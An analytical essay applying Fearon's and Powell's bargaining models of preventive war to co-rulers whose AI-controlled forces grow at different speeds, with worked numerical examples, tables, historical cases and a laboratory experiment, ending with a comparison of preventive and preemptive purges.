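# Preventive purges among co-rulers whose AI capabilities grow at different speeds

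## Co-rulers, AI-controlled force and promises nobody can enforce

A preventive purge is the forcible removal of one member of a ruling group, by dismissal, arrest or killing, because the other members expect that member to be stronger later. The idea comes from the study of war, where historians and political scientists have long asked why a declining state sometimes attacks a rising one while it still has the upper hand. The same fear of a growing rival can arise among co-rulers, a small number of people who jointly control a regime and each have some force of their own. The rising ruler is the one whose power the others expect to grow relative to theirs, and the others are the declining rulers. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because AI systems can run weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks, and one ruler's systems may improve much faster than another's.

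### Shared rule without an enforcer

Few dictators rule alone. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, point out that most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party, and that regimes with neither often keep a ruling council or a politburo. They argue that a dictator seldom controls enough resources to govern alone, so he recruits allies who hold power of their own and promises them a share of the proceeds. No one can enforce that promise, because an authority strong enough to do so could also check the rulers, which they don't want. If the dictator cheats, the allies' only remedy is to rebel in favour of a challenger. In Boix and Svolik's model, the dictator needs allies only while his own share of power is too small to keep him in office without them.

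The threshold has been hard to reach because rulers have needed people to use force for them. Security forces can refuse an order, and if a government antagonises them too much, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes. Automation weakens both checks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe the end point as a military and police force of drones and robots that follows a dictator's orders with total loyalty. He would no longer need a coalition of supporters to administer the state or put down an uprising.

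No government has such a force today. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots* that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former minister, wants to see an assault without infantry within a year, which implies that armies still need infantry. But governments are clearly moving toward such a force. TechSpot's *Pentagon unveils AutoWarCom, a new four-star command* (2026) describes an American plan to put AI, drones and robots under a command of their own.

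Suppose the technology has gone further and three people have taken power together. Ruler 1 runs the intelligence service and its data centres, ruler 2 the army's drones, and ruler 3 the police and their surveillance network. Each commands AI systems that obey nobody else. They split the revenue and the senior appointments three ways, and for now any two could defeat the third. But ruler 1's systems have begun to speed up their own development, and all three rulers have seen forecasts that ruler 1 could probably defeat the other two together within a year. Ruler 1 offers to keep the three-way split permanently, and may well mean it. Rulers 2 and 3 know that in a year nobody could hold ruler 1 to the offer. They could arrest ruler 1 tonight, but doing so would put their own lives at some risk and would certainly wreck part of what the three rulers own. Would they do it?

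### Why the rulers should be able to agree

The expectation that ruler 1 will come to dominate the others does not by itself explain why they would attack first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that because fighting is costly and both sides know it beforehand, both should prefer some peaceful settlement to the fight. The rising side in particular does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has a reason to offer concessions, now and later, that would make the others content to leave it alone. To explain a preventive purge, we also need to know what stops it from doing so.

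In a numerical example that leaves out ruler 3, rulers 1 and 2 have a total of 1 to divide. If they fight, ruler 1 wins with probability 0.4 and ruler 2 with probability 0.6. The fight destroys 20 percent of the total, and the winner takes all of the remaining 0.8.

- Ruler 1 can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from fighting, and so accepts any share from 0.32 up.
- Ruler 2 can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and so accepts leaving ruler 1 as much as 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

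Any share for ruler 1 between 0.32 and 0.52 therefore leaves both rulers better off than a fight would. This is the bargaining range, the set of divisions of power and wealth that every side prefers to fighting. If ruler 1 gets 0.42 and ruler 2 gets 0.58, for instance, each gets 0.10 more than a fight would bring on average. The range is 0.20 wide, equal to the share the fight would destroy. In general, if ruler 1 wins with probability p and the fight destroys a share d, the range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d.

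Powell values a fight this way in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, multiplying the chance of winning by the fraction that survives. Fearon instead subtracts a separate cost for each side, and reaches the same conclusion. In his example, two players bargain over $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

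Inequality between the rulers does not by itself eliminate the range. If ruler 1's chance of winning were 0.7, the range would run from 0.56 to 0.76, just as wide as before. Ruler 2 would get less but would still do better by accepting than by fighting. The width depends on d, the share of the total that fighting destroys. If a purge destroyed only 2 percent, the range at p = 0.4 would shrink to between 0.392 and 0.412, and a small misjudgement by either ruler could make them miss it. Nobody knows how AI would affect d. A swift arrest by drones might damage very little, while a fight in which each ruler's systems sabotage the other's data centres and power supply could ruin most of what they were fighting over.

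Fearon's result depends on a few assumptions that fit co-rulers unevenly. He treats each side as a single decision-maker who weighs all the losses from war, and sets aside leaders who enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Co-rulers fit this assumption somewhat better than states do, since a ruler who loses a purge may lose his life, although harm to the public still doesn't count unless the rulers care about it. Fearon also assumes that leaders dislike gambles that could end in total defeat, and he likens the exceptions to compulsive gamblers. This assumption is less safe for people who came to power in a coup, because they have already staked their lives once.

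Finally, the thing in dispute must be divisible, and supreme command is hard to divide. Fearon replies that money, side deals, taking turns or drawing lots can usually substitute for division. He notes that Mafia bosses seem to have avoided wars by using lotteries to allot construction contracts among families. Co-rulers could rotate the chairmanship or trade it for revenue. A co-ruler might refuse to give up the chair when his turn ended, but that is a problem of trust rather than divisibility.

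### Two reasons why bargains fail

If a range of acceptable bargains nearly always exists, rational rulers need a reason to miss it. Fearon finds two that he considers convincing.

One reason deals fail is private information that its holder has a motive to misstate. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 9,000 for a used car, and the seller would accept 8,000. Hoping for a bargain, the buyer insists that 7,000 is the limit. The seller believes it and leaves, so they miss a sale at 8,500 that both would have welcomed. Ignorance alone does not explain the failure, because the two could have told each other the truth. The buyer lied because the truth would have raised the price.

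Among rulers, the hidden fact is often one side's strength. Suppose that ruler 1 privately puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while ruler 2 still puts its own chance at 0.6. Ruler 1 now insists on a share of at least 0.56 and ruler 2 on at least 0.48. Together they demand 1.04, which is more than there is to divide. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence about both armies, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not close the gap by talking, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia to prevent it.

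AI-controlled force may make such misjudgements more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a secret cyberattack may have compromised one side before a confrontation begins. The paper is about states, but a co-ruler would seem to face the same difficulty as the Japanese government, since a demonstration convincing enough to impress the others might also show them what to defend against.

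The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain would suit everyone, but someone will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop them. A small air-taxi firm would gladly pay for an employee's pilot training in return for five years' service, and the employee would gladly accept. Once qualified, however, the employee could earn twice as much at an airline. If no court will enforce the contract, both expect the employee to leave, so the firm does not pay and the employee does not learn to fly. More information would not help, because neither side has lied or misjudged anything.

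The three rulers in the council are in much the same position. In the two-ruler example, ruler 1 might accept 0.42 today, when its chance of winning is 0.4. If that chance later rises to 0.7, ruler 1 can expect 0.56 from a fight and has good reason to demand more than 0.42, even if its original promise was sincere. Ruler 2 anticipates this. Powell showed that when power shifts enough, the rising side cannot credibly offer as much as the declining side can get by fighting now.

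Powell argues for giving commitment problems more attention than hidden information. A quarter of civil wars last ten years or longer, and a tenth last more than twenty-five. After a few years of fighting, each side knows the other's strength and resolve quite well, so hidden information is unlikely to be what keeps them fighting. He calls this emphasis a research "bet" and allows that uncertainty may still play an important role in how fights start. A purge can be over in a night, before the rulers have time to learn the truth about each other, so evidence from long civil wars gives little reason to ignore hidden information when explaining purges. The case of the rising ruler is still mainly a commitment problem, because the danger would remain even if the rulers knew everything about one another's systems.

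### What the purge argument assumes

For rulers 2 and 3 to have the motive and the means that the argument ascribes to them, five things must hold together.

1. The rulers control their AI systems separately. If all three depended on one installation that none of them could operate without the others, its progress would favour nobody.
2. AI yields coercive power, the ability to arrest, kill or disable opponents, and yields it soon enough to matter. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon cautions that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of organisational decisions before it becomes a working force.
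3. The gap widens, and the declining rulers expect it to. The expectation can do the damage without the fact. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state.
4. No court, army, party or foreign patron stands above the rulers and can punish whoever breaks the agreement.
5. A purge can succeed now. The plotters must reach the rising ruler and also seize or switch off that ruler's systems, which might otherwise go on fighting after the arrest.

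Co-rulers differ most from states on the fifth premise, and the literature on AI and preventive attack is about states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that fear of a rival's sudden growth may tempt governments to strike, and notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage. However, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, and think a war to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI is more likely than a war to prevent one.

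Applying any of this to co-rulers is an extension, and the reassuring parts apply less well to them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, though they add that either might risk it if the other's AI were visibly racing ahead. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with far superior AI could not safely invade a country that can still destroy some of its cities after being attacked. A co-ruler who works in the same building as the others ordinarily has no comparable deterrent. AI systems with standing orders to avenge their owner could perhaps provide one, but this is speculation.

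The bargaining theory needs less adapting. Powell applies the commitment problem to rival factions in weakly institutionalised states as well as to countries, because neither has an authority above it with a monopoly on force. The extension to co-rulers adds that the shift in power comes from AI systems under one ruler's personal command.

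## How an expected shift in power can defeat every bargain

When rulers 1 and 2 had a single total to divide, they could always find a split that both preferred to a fight. But co-rulers divide revenue and offices every year, and an agreement made this year binds neither of them next year. Suppose, then, that they divide a new total of 1 each year, and that whoever wins a fight keeps everything from then on.

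They also need a way to compare a share now with a share later. The discount factor, δ, measures how much a ruler values the next period relative to this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. At δ = 0.95, next year's revenue counts for 95 percent of its value today, and revenue the year after for about 90 percent. An income of 1 a year forever is then worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20 years' revenue. δ is close to 1 for a patient ruler and lower for one who expects to die or retire soon.

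### What the rising ruler will demand later

Fearon's model of preventive war has a rising state, A, and a declining state, B. Here ruler 1 takes the place of A and ruler 2 the place of B. Every year ruler 1 announces the share it will take, and ruler 2 either gives in or fights. Ruler 1 would win a fight this year with probability p1, and from next year on with a higher probability, p2. These probabilities are the same whoever attacks, so the model leaves out any advantage of surprise. If there is a fight, ruler 2 suffers a one-off loss, cB. Both rulers know all these numbers, so neither can bluff.

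Ruler 2 has to work backwards from next year. If it fights then, it can expect (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB. Ruler 1 will therefore raise its demand until ruler 2 is only just willing to accept, which happens at

x2 = p2 + cB(1 − δ).

The last term converts the one-off cost into a yearly amount. At δ = 0.95, for example, avoiding a cost of 4 is worth 0.2 a year forever. Ruler 1's share can exceed its chance of winning by that much, because ruler 2 would rather give up the extra than fight.

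This year ruler 1 can be as generous as it likes, but only with this year's revenue. If it hands over all of it, ruler 2 gets 1 now and whatever ruler 1 leaves it from next year on, which comes to 1 + δ(1 − x2)/(1 − δ). By fighting now, ruler 2 can expect (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB. Fighting is better when

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

The left-hand side is the rise in ruler 1's chance of winning, with the later chance discounted because it counts only from next year. The right-hand side is small because waiting saves ruler 2 little. Next year, ruler 1 will demand enough to leave ruler 2 with only what it could get by fighting then, minus the cost of that fight. Waiting therefore only delays the cost by a year, which saves ruler 2 cB(1 − δ). Spread over all future years, this saving is multiplied by 1 − δ again.

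If p1 = 0.4, δ = 0.95 and fighting costs ruler 2 four years' revenue, the right-hand side is 0.01, and ruler 2 attacks if p2 is above about 0.432. Ruler 2 would therefore give up four years' revenue to prevent a rise of little more than three percentage points in ruler 1's chance of winning.

If the two could permanently fix ruler 1's share at 0.42, both would do better than by fighting this year. Fearon notes that ruler 2 also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept a higher demand, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to attack now. But ruler 1 knows that when next year comes, ruler 2 will do at least as well by giving in as by fighting.

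### The most a rising ruler can credibly offer

Fearon's inequality depends on the details of his game, in which the rising side makes all the demands. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) looked for something more general and found one mechanism behind work on revolutions, civil wars, public debt and international conflict. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, then applied it to preventive war. He makes four assumptions about two sides that divide a flow of benefits:

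- Neither side can bind itself to a future division.
- Each can use some form of power, such as a coup or a war, to lock in an expected share of the flow.
- Using power destroys part of the flow.
- The amounts that the two sides can lock in change over time.

A ruler's lock-in payoff is what it can expect to secure by fighting now, whatever the others do. Powell writes M1(t) and M2(t) for the lock-in payoffs of rulers 1 and 2 in year t, and B for the value of all revenue from now on, which is 1/(1 − δ). This B is unrelated to Fearon's state B.

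Ruler 1 wants to buy ruler 2 off. It can hand over this year's revenue, worth 1, and promise a share of later revenue as well. But nobody will believe a promise that leaves ruler 1 with less than M1(t+1), because that is what it could take by force next year. Its largest credible offer is therefore

1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)].

If ruler 2 can lock in more than this by fighting now, it will fight. This year's revenue and the discounted value of the rest make up the whole, so 1 + δB is the same as B. Using that, and subtracting M1(t) from both sides, Powell arrives at what he calls the inefficiency condition:

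δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The left-hand side measures how much ruler 1's lock-in payoff grows from one year to the next. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus both rulers' lock-in payoffs. When the growth exceeds the surplus, no peaceful division can satisfy ruler 2 now and ruler 1 later.

In the two-ruler example, ruler 1 wins a fight with probability 0.4, a fight destroys a share d = 0.2 of all revenue from then on, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Total revenue is worth 20. By fighting, ruler 1 can secure an expected 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = 6.4 and ruler 2 an expected 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6, which leaves a surplus of 4. The power shift Δ is the amount by which ruler 1's chance of winning rises next year, and the rise is permanent.

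With a shift of 0.30, ruler 1 will be able to lock in 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 next year, which is worth 10.64 today. That is 4.24 more than its present 6.4. Because this increase is larger than the surplus of 4, ruler 2 strikes. With a shift of 0.20, the increase is only 2.72, so ruler 2 can wait. The table shows the same choice from ruler 2's side.

| Power shift Δ | Smallest yearly share ruler 1 will accept later | Ruler 2's payoff from striking now | Ruler 2's best payoff from waiting | Result |
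|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 9.60 | 10.88 | Peace |
| 0.284 | 0.547 | 9.60 | 9.60 | Ruler 2 is indifferent |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 9.60 | 9.36 | Strike |

For very patient rulers, the condition shrinks to

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what ruler 2 gains by fighting at today's odds instead of next year's, and the right side is what the fight destroys. At d = 0.2, the threshold is a shift of 0.25. It rises to about 0.284 at δ = 0.95, because a less patient ruler 2 puts more weight on the whole year's revenue it can collect before ruler 1 grows stronger.

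The bargaining ranges lead to the same conclusion. After a shift of 0.20, today's range of 0.32 to 0.52 rises to 0.48 to 0.68, so a permanent share of 0.50 would satisfy both rulers before and after the shift. After a shift of 0.30, the range rises to 0.56 to 0.76, and no single share falls inside both today's range and the new one. The least ruler 1 will accept next year is then more than ruler 2 is willing to concede over the whole period.

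A smaller shift in power can cause a fight when fighting destroys less. If a purge destroyed only 2 percent, patient rulers would fight over a shift just above 0.02. If it destroyed more than 37.5 percent, ruler 2 would not strike in this example even if ruler 1 would later be certain of victory, because ruler 1 would still leave ruler 2 a large share to avoid the damage.

### Damage that fades and damage that lasts

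A shift of 0.032 starts a fight in Fearon's version of the example, while Powell's condition requires a shift of 0.284. Part of the gap arises because a fight in Fearon's model does a fixed amount of damage once, while a fight in Powell's destroys a share of every year's revenue from then on.

The difference between a one-off cost and a lasting loss grows as the rulers become more patient. When δ is 0.95, the total is worth 20 years' revenue, so a one-off cost of four years' revenue takes a fifth of it. When δ is 0.99, the total is worth 100 years' revenue and the same cost takes only 4 percent, while a lasting loss of a fifth still takes a fifth. If each ruler bears a one-off cost of two years' revenue, the threshold shift in Powell's condition is about 0.23 at δ = 0.95 but only 0.04 at δ = 0.99. With a lasting loss of 20 percent, the threshold falls only from 0.284 to about 0.26.

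Whether a purge causes one-off or lasting losses depends on what it damages. A night of street fighting, a burnt-out ministry and a few months of confusion are one-off losses. So is a wrecked data centre, if the winner can rebuild it in a year or two. But purging ruler 1 may do lasting damage if it kills or scatters the only engineers who understand ruler 1's AI systems, or if ruler 1 deletes those systems in response. It may also leave the survivors so suspicious of each other that they never again share information freely.

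The lasting loss seems the better description for a ruler rising through AI, because the systems that make ruler 1 dangerous are probably also the most productive thing the rulers own. If ruler 2 could seize them intact, however, it would lose little by striking, and even Powell's condition would hold for small shifts.

### Who sets the terms

The other part of the gap comes from who makes the offers. In Fearon's game the rising side does, so it keeps everything the two save by not fighting. Powell has the declining side make the offers when he derives the condition for preventive war, Δ(1 − d) > d. Ruler 2 then concedes only as much as ruler 1 could take by force, and keeps the saving for itself. Powell notes that a side with more bargaining power can tolerate a larger shift in the odds.

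The cushion is large. If the lasting loss stays at 20 percent and δ at 0.95, but ruler 1 dictates the terms from next year on, ruler 1 will leave ruler 2 only what ruler 2 could get by fighting. After a shift of 0.20, this is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of each year's revenue. Even if ruler 2 also gets all of this year's revenue, waiting is worth 7.08 years' revenue to it, against 9.60 from striking. The shift that the table lists as peaceful therefore leads to a purge, as does any shift above about 0.034. To prevent a purge at a shift of 0.20, ruler 1 would have to pay ruler 2 more than three and a half years' revenue at once, but it has only one year's revenue to give.

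Powell's condition is therefore sufficient for a fight but not necessary. Above 0.284, no negotiating procedure can prevent a fight. Between 0.034 and 0.284, peace depends on the share of the saving that ruler 2 can still claim once it is the weaker party. If patient rulers always split the saving equally, the threshold would be 0.125. A ruler whose systems had just overtaken everyone else's would presumably expect to set the terms, so for co-rulers the lower part of this interval deserves more attention than the formula suggests.

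In Powell's later chapter on shifting power, the rising side makes the offers and revenue varies from year to year. Fights are more likely in bad years because the rising side has less to pay with. A regime that had borrowed heavily to build data centres might be in this position, expecting large gains later but with very little cash now.

Powell still has doubts about the mechanism. His general condition seems to require a very large shift, and a side that sees itself falling behind can usually offset some of it by spending more on arms. He finds sudden shifts easy to explain in a legislature, where a few seats can turn a minority into a majority, but much harder to explain where institutions are weak. Whether AI can explain them there depends on how quickly it turns into usable force and whether ruler 2 can spend enough to restore parity. Ruler 1 may also choose to build up its power, in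 which case rivals who can see the build-up may deter it in advance, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

Keeping pace with a rival can also lead to a fight. In a separate model, Powell lets both sides spend part of their revenue on arms every year. If they are patient, at least one of them prefers to fight once fighting would destroy a smaller share than the two must together spend on deterrence forever. If rulers 1 and 2 each had to put 12 percent of the total into AI forces, or 24 percent together, one of them would prefer a fight that destroyed 20 percent, even if the odds of winning never shifted. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

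### When purges become cheaper for the rising ruler

So far we have assumed that a purge destroys the same share this year and next. Fearon and Powell both hold the losses from fighting constant in their preventive-war models, but these losses can vary. Powell discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite can overthrow a government of the poor with little loss during a recession. The government would like to promise low taxes for good, but everyone expects it to raise them once the economy recovers and the losses from a coup become too large. The elite therefore strikes during the recession.

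AI could also reduce what the rising ruler loses in a purge. At present, ruler 1 could remove ruler 2 only by fighting the army's drones, and might lose the officers and technicians who keep them flying. A year later, ruler 1's systems may be able to take over the drones undamaged and run them without those people. Ruler 1 would then be more likely to win and would have more left after winning. Neither Fearon nor Powell works out this case, but Powell's arithmetic is simple to extend to it.

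Suppose the rulers are patient and ruler 1's chance of winning rises by 0.20, from 0.4 to 0.6. As before, ruler 2 makes the offers. If it strikes now, while its own chance of winning is 0.6, it can secure an expected 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of each year's revenue.

- If a purge next year would still destroy 0.2, ruler 1 can lock in 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. That leaves up to 0.52 for ruler 2, which waits.
- If a purge by ruler 1 next year would destroy only 0.05, ruler 1 can lock in 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. That leaves at most 0.43 for ruler 2, which strikes.

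The change in the odds is the same in both cases. Peace ends when the expected damage from a later purge drops below about 0.13. The damage ruler 1 would do to its own prize by attacking had protected ruler 2, and less destructive purges remove much of that protection.

Less destructive purges do not defeat every bargain by themselves, however. If ruler 1's chance of winning stayed at 0.4, even a purge that destroyed nothing would let it lock in only 0.40 a year, and ruler 2 could keep 0.60 without a fight. But less destructive purges do reduce the shift in power needed to trigger a strike. For patient rulers with these numbers, the threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.15 when the loss from a later purge is 0.05, and to 0.12 when it is zero.

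Rulers who compare only the strength of their forces would therefore underestimate the danger. An AI system that can freeze accounts, lock an opponent out of the command network or persuade its guards to stand aside may do little to change the odds in a full-scale fight. But if it would let ruler 1 take everything without destroying anything, ruler 2 has a reason to strike before the system is ready. The numbers above are only illustrative.

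### Fear of the later peace

Ruler 1 never attacks in these calculations. If ruler 2 waited, ruler 1 would grow stronger and demand more, and ruler 2 would give in. Fearon concludes that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain.

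Fearon reads part of the crisis of 1914 in the same way. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue an aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could have broken up Austria-Hungary without any attack on Germany. Russia could have promised restraint, but it would have had a strong incentive to break that promise once it was stronger. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it produced the war alone, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

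A laboratory experiment in *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) separates the fear of a bad peace from the fear of being attacked by letting only the declining player start a fight. Pairs of students at a university in Nanjing bargained over 10 tokens in each of two stages, with the rising player making the offer each time. A fight at either stage cancelled any earlier division, cost each player 5 tokens and gave all 20 to the winner. The declining player had a 0.8 probability of winning a fight in the first stage but only 0.3 in the second.

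An immediate fight is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. A fight in the second stage is worth only 1, so a declining player who has already accepted a reasonable first offer will accept getting nothing in the second stage. The most the rising player can credibly offer is the 10 tokens of the first stage, which is 1 less than an immediate fight is worth. In a second version, the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage is 0.7. An immediate fight is then worth 9 tokens, so an offer of 10 should prevent it.

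In theory, the declining player should always fight at once in the first version and never in the second. In practice, it fought at once in 56.6 percent of cases in the first version and 41.0 percent in the second. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, these rates were 46.8 and 25.1 percent. When the rising player's promise for the second stage was binding, the rate in the first version fell to 44.3 percent. It might have fallen further, but in 42 percent of cases the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens that a fight was worth.

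The cost of fighting had a larger effect. Raising it from 5 tokens to 9 cut early fights to 26.8 percent, and lowering it to 1 raised them to 71.8 percent. Abbink and colleagues kept the cost the same in both stages, so they did not test what happens when purges become cheaper only later. They also cite an earlier experiment by Tingley, who found more preventive wars when players gave more weight to the future, as the theory predicts.

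The results support Fearon's claim that a player may strike without fearing attack, but they give much less support to the idea of a sharp threshold. Many players kept the peace when they should have fought, and many others fought despite being offered enough. Letting players exchange non-binding messages before each round cut early fights from 56.6 to 28.9 percent, though in theory such messages should make no difference. The players were students playing for about ten dollars, and people who have seized a state may be more calculating and less trusting.

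Fearon's distinction is harder to maintain for co-rulers than for states, because the later peace may include ruler 2's removal. Suppose ruler 1, once it is stronger, offers ruler 2 a generous pension in return for command of the drones. In principle, this is another way to divide the total, and ruler 2 should accept if the pension is worth more than a fight. But ruler 1 could stop paying after the handover, because ruler 2 would no longer have drones to enforce the deal.

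Fearon describes a similar problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. One main reason was that Finland feared he would use them to press for more. Drawing on Fearon's later work, Powell explains that such bargains can survive if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but can collapse if a single concession changes it suddenly. A co-ruler could perhaps give up its forces one unit at a time, but dismissal takes them all away at once.

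If ruler 2 expects to face that choice, it can no longer count on the share that made waiting attractive. A patient ruler 2 that refuses to be dismissed could fight this year for 0.48 a year, but after a power shift of 0.20 it would have to fight next year for 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 a year. Any expected shift would then be reason enough to strike. If ruler 2 would get 0.52 a year from peace, even a chance of about 8 percent that ruler 1 will instead remove it and leave it with nothing makes striking the better choice.

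So Fearon is right that ruler 2 need not expect an attack to strike first. But his distinction between a bad peace and an attack is hard to draw for co-rulers, because an arrest that nobody dares to resist has elements of both. The prospect of removal can also turn a shift in power that ruler 2 would have tolerated into a reason for a purge.

The 8 percent figure is calculated by valuing ruler 2's life as one more share of revenue, but a failed purge may be fatal. Ruler 2 has a 40 percent chance of losing if it strikes now. If it cared only about surviving, and the loser of a purge always died, it would strike only if it thought ruler 1 was more than 40 percent likely to kill it later.

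## How a preventive purge differs from a preemptive one

Among rulers who share a building, whoever strikes first probably has a better chance of winning, although the analysis so far has assumed that it makes no difference who starts the fight. If ruler 2 arrests ruler 1 in the night, ruler 1's systems may never receive an order to resist. If ruler 1 moves first, the army's drones may never take off. A preemptive purge is one carried out to gain this first-strike advantage or to deny it to someone else, and it can happen even if nobody's AI is improving.

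### When striking first pays

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers in a place without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. An agreement to leave each other alone would therefore be better for both than a gunfight, but neither can trust the other to keep it, because each would do best by breaking it by stealth.

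People who deal with each other for years can often sustain an agreement by retaliating when one of them breaks it. The gunslingers can't do this because the one who is betrayed is killed. Neither can co-rulers if a purge removes its victim permanently.

In Fearon's model, side A wins with probability pf if it attacks first, ps if the other side does, and p if both attack at once. Surprise is an advantage when pf > p > ps. Let ruler 1 be A and ruler 2 be B, and let cA and cB be what a fight costs each of them. Ruler 1 will respect a division only if its share is at least pf − cA. Ruler 2 will respect it only if ruler 1's share is at most ps + cB. No share meets both conditions when

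pf − ps > cA + cB,

that is, when the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined cost of fighting.

Powell states the condition in terms of d, the share of the total that a fight destroys. Ruler 1 wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if ruler 2 does, so the advantage of striking first is 2f. No division is stable when

2f(1 − d) > d.

The table applies this to the two rulers of the earlier example, with p = 0.4 and d = 0.2.

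| f | Least ruler 1 will accept | Least ruler 2 will accept | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | Peace possible |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.88 | Peace possible |
| 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.04 | No stable division |

In the last row, an open fight is worth 0.32 to ruler 1 and 0.48 to ruler 2, so both would do better with a split of 0.42 and 0.58. But ruler 1 could expect 0.44 by striking first, and ruler 2 could expect 0.60. Powell therefore stresses that the bargaining range still exists. Both rulers prefer many divisions to an open fight, but under any division they agreed on, at least one of them would be tempted to strike first.

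An advantage for the attacker can also mean other things, which Fearon shows have different effects. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of stable bargains narrows, but some always remain. If fights end more often in total victory or total defeat, peace may become safer, because people who care most about survival will be more reluctant to gamble. AI could have any of these effects. The gunslingers' problem arises only from weapons that work much better against an unprepared rival than against one on guard. One example is an attack that exploits an undisclosed flaw in ruler 2's command software, which ruler 2 would repair if warned.

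Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often makes every bargain unstable. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he does not find them reasoning that one side would attack no matter how they settled their disputes. Such reasoning would have been odd, since they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle by leaving fewer stable bargains. In the table, an f of 0.05 shrinks the range of stable bargains from 0.20 to 0.12.

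His point about 1914 also applies to co-rulers. If they could have arrested one another on any night since they took power, surprise alone cannot explain why one of them would do it this year. Something must have changed, and faster growth in ruler 1's AI is an obvious candidate explanation.

### Comparing the two motives

Levy, in *Preventive War*, separates the motives by what the attacker wants. Leaders who preempt do not want a war but feel that they have no choice, because they expect the other side to attack at any moment. Leaders with a preventive motive do want a war now, because they fear having to fight later on worse terms. Applied to co-rulers, the main differences are these:

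| | Preventive purge | Preemptive purge |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants to strike | The declining rulers | Any ruler, including the rising one |
| What they fear | Being weaker later, even if nobody attacks them | An attack that has the advantage of surprise |
| Usual time scale | Months or years | Hours or days |
| Would equal growth remove the motive? | Yes | No |
| Would a defence against surprise remove it? | No | Yes |

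If ruler 2's systems improved as fast as ruler 1's, the odds would stay the same and ruler 2 would lose nothing by waiting, so there would be no motive for a preventive purge. Equal growth wouldn't remove the motive for a preemptive purge, however, because either ruler could still gain by striking first. A defence against surprise would remove that motive by reducing f, the advantage of striking first, to zero. Ruler 2 might still purge preventively, since in the earlier calculations ruler 2 struck without any such advantage.

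The time scale is the least reliable of these signs. If ruler 1's next AI system will be ready tomorrow and will make ruler 1 unbeatable, ruler 2 has to strike tonight, but its motive is still preventive. Who makes the first open move doesn't establish the motive either. Levy notes that leaders with a preventive motive sometimes try to provoke the other side into starting the war, so that it gets the blame. In 1914, for example, German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Ruler 2 might similarly goad ruler 1 into openly breaking the agreement if the guards would be more willing to arrest an obvious traitor.

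### Why Powell treats them as one mechanism

Powell argues that both motives arise from the same mechanism, in which one side's lock-in payoff is about to grow by more than the bargaining surplus. For a preventive purge, that growth comes from a change in the rulers' forces, whereas for a preemptive purge it comes from the decision to wait.

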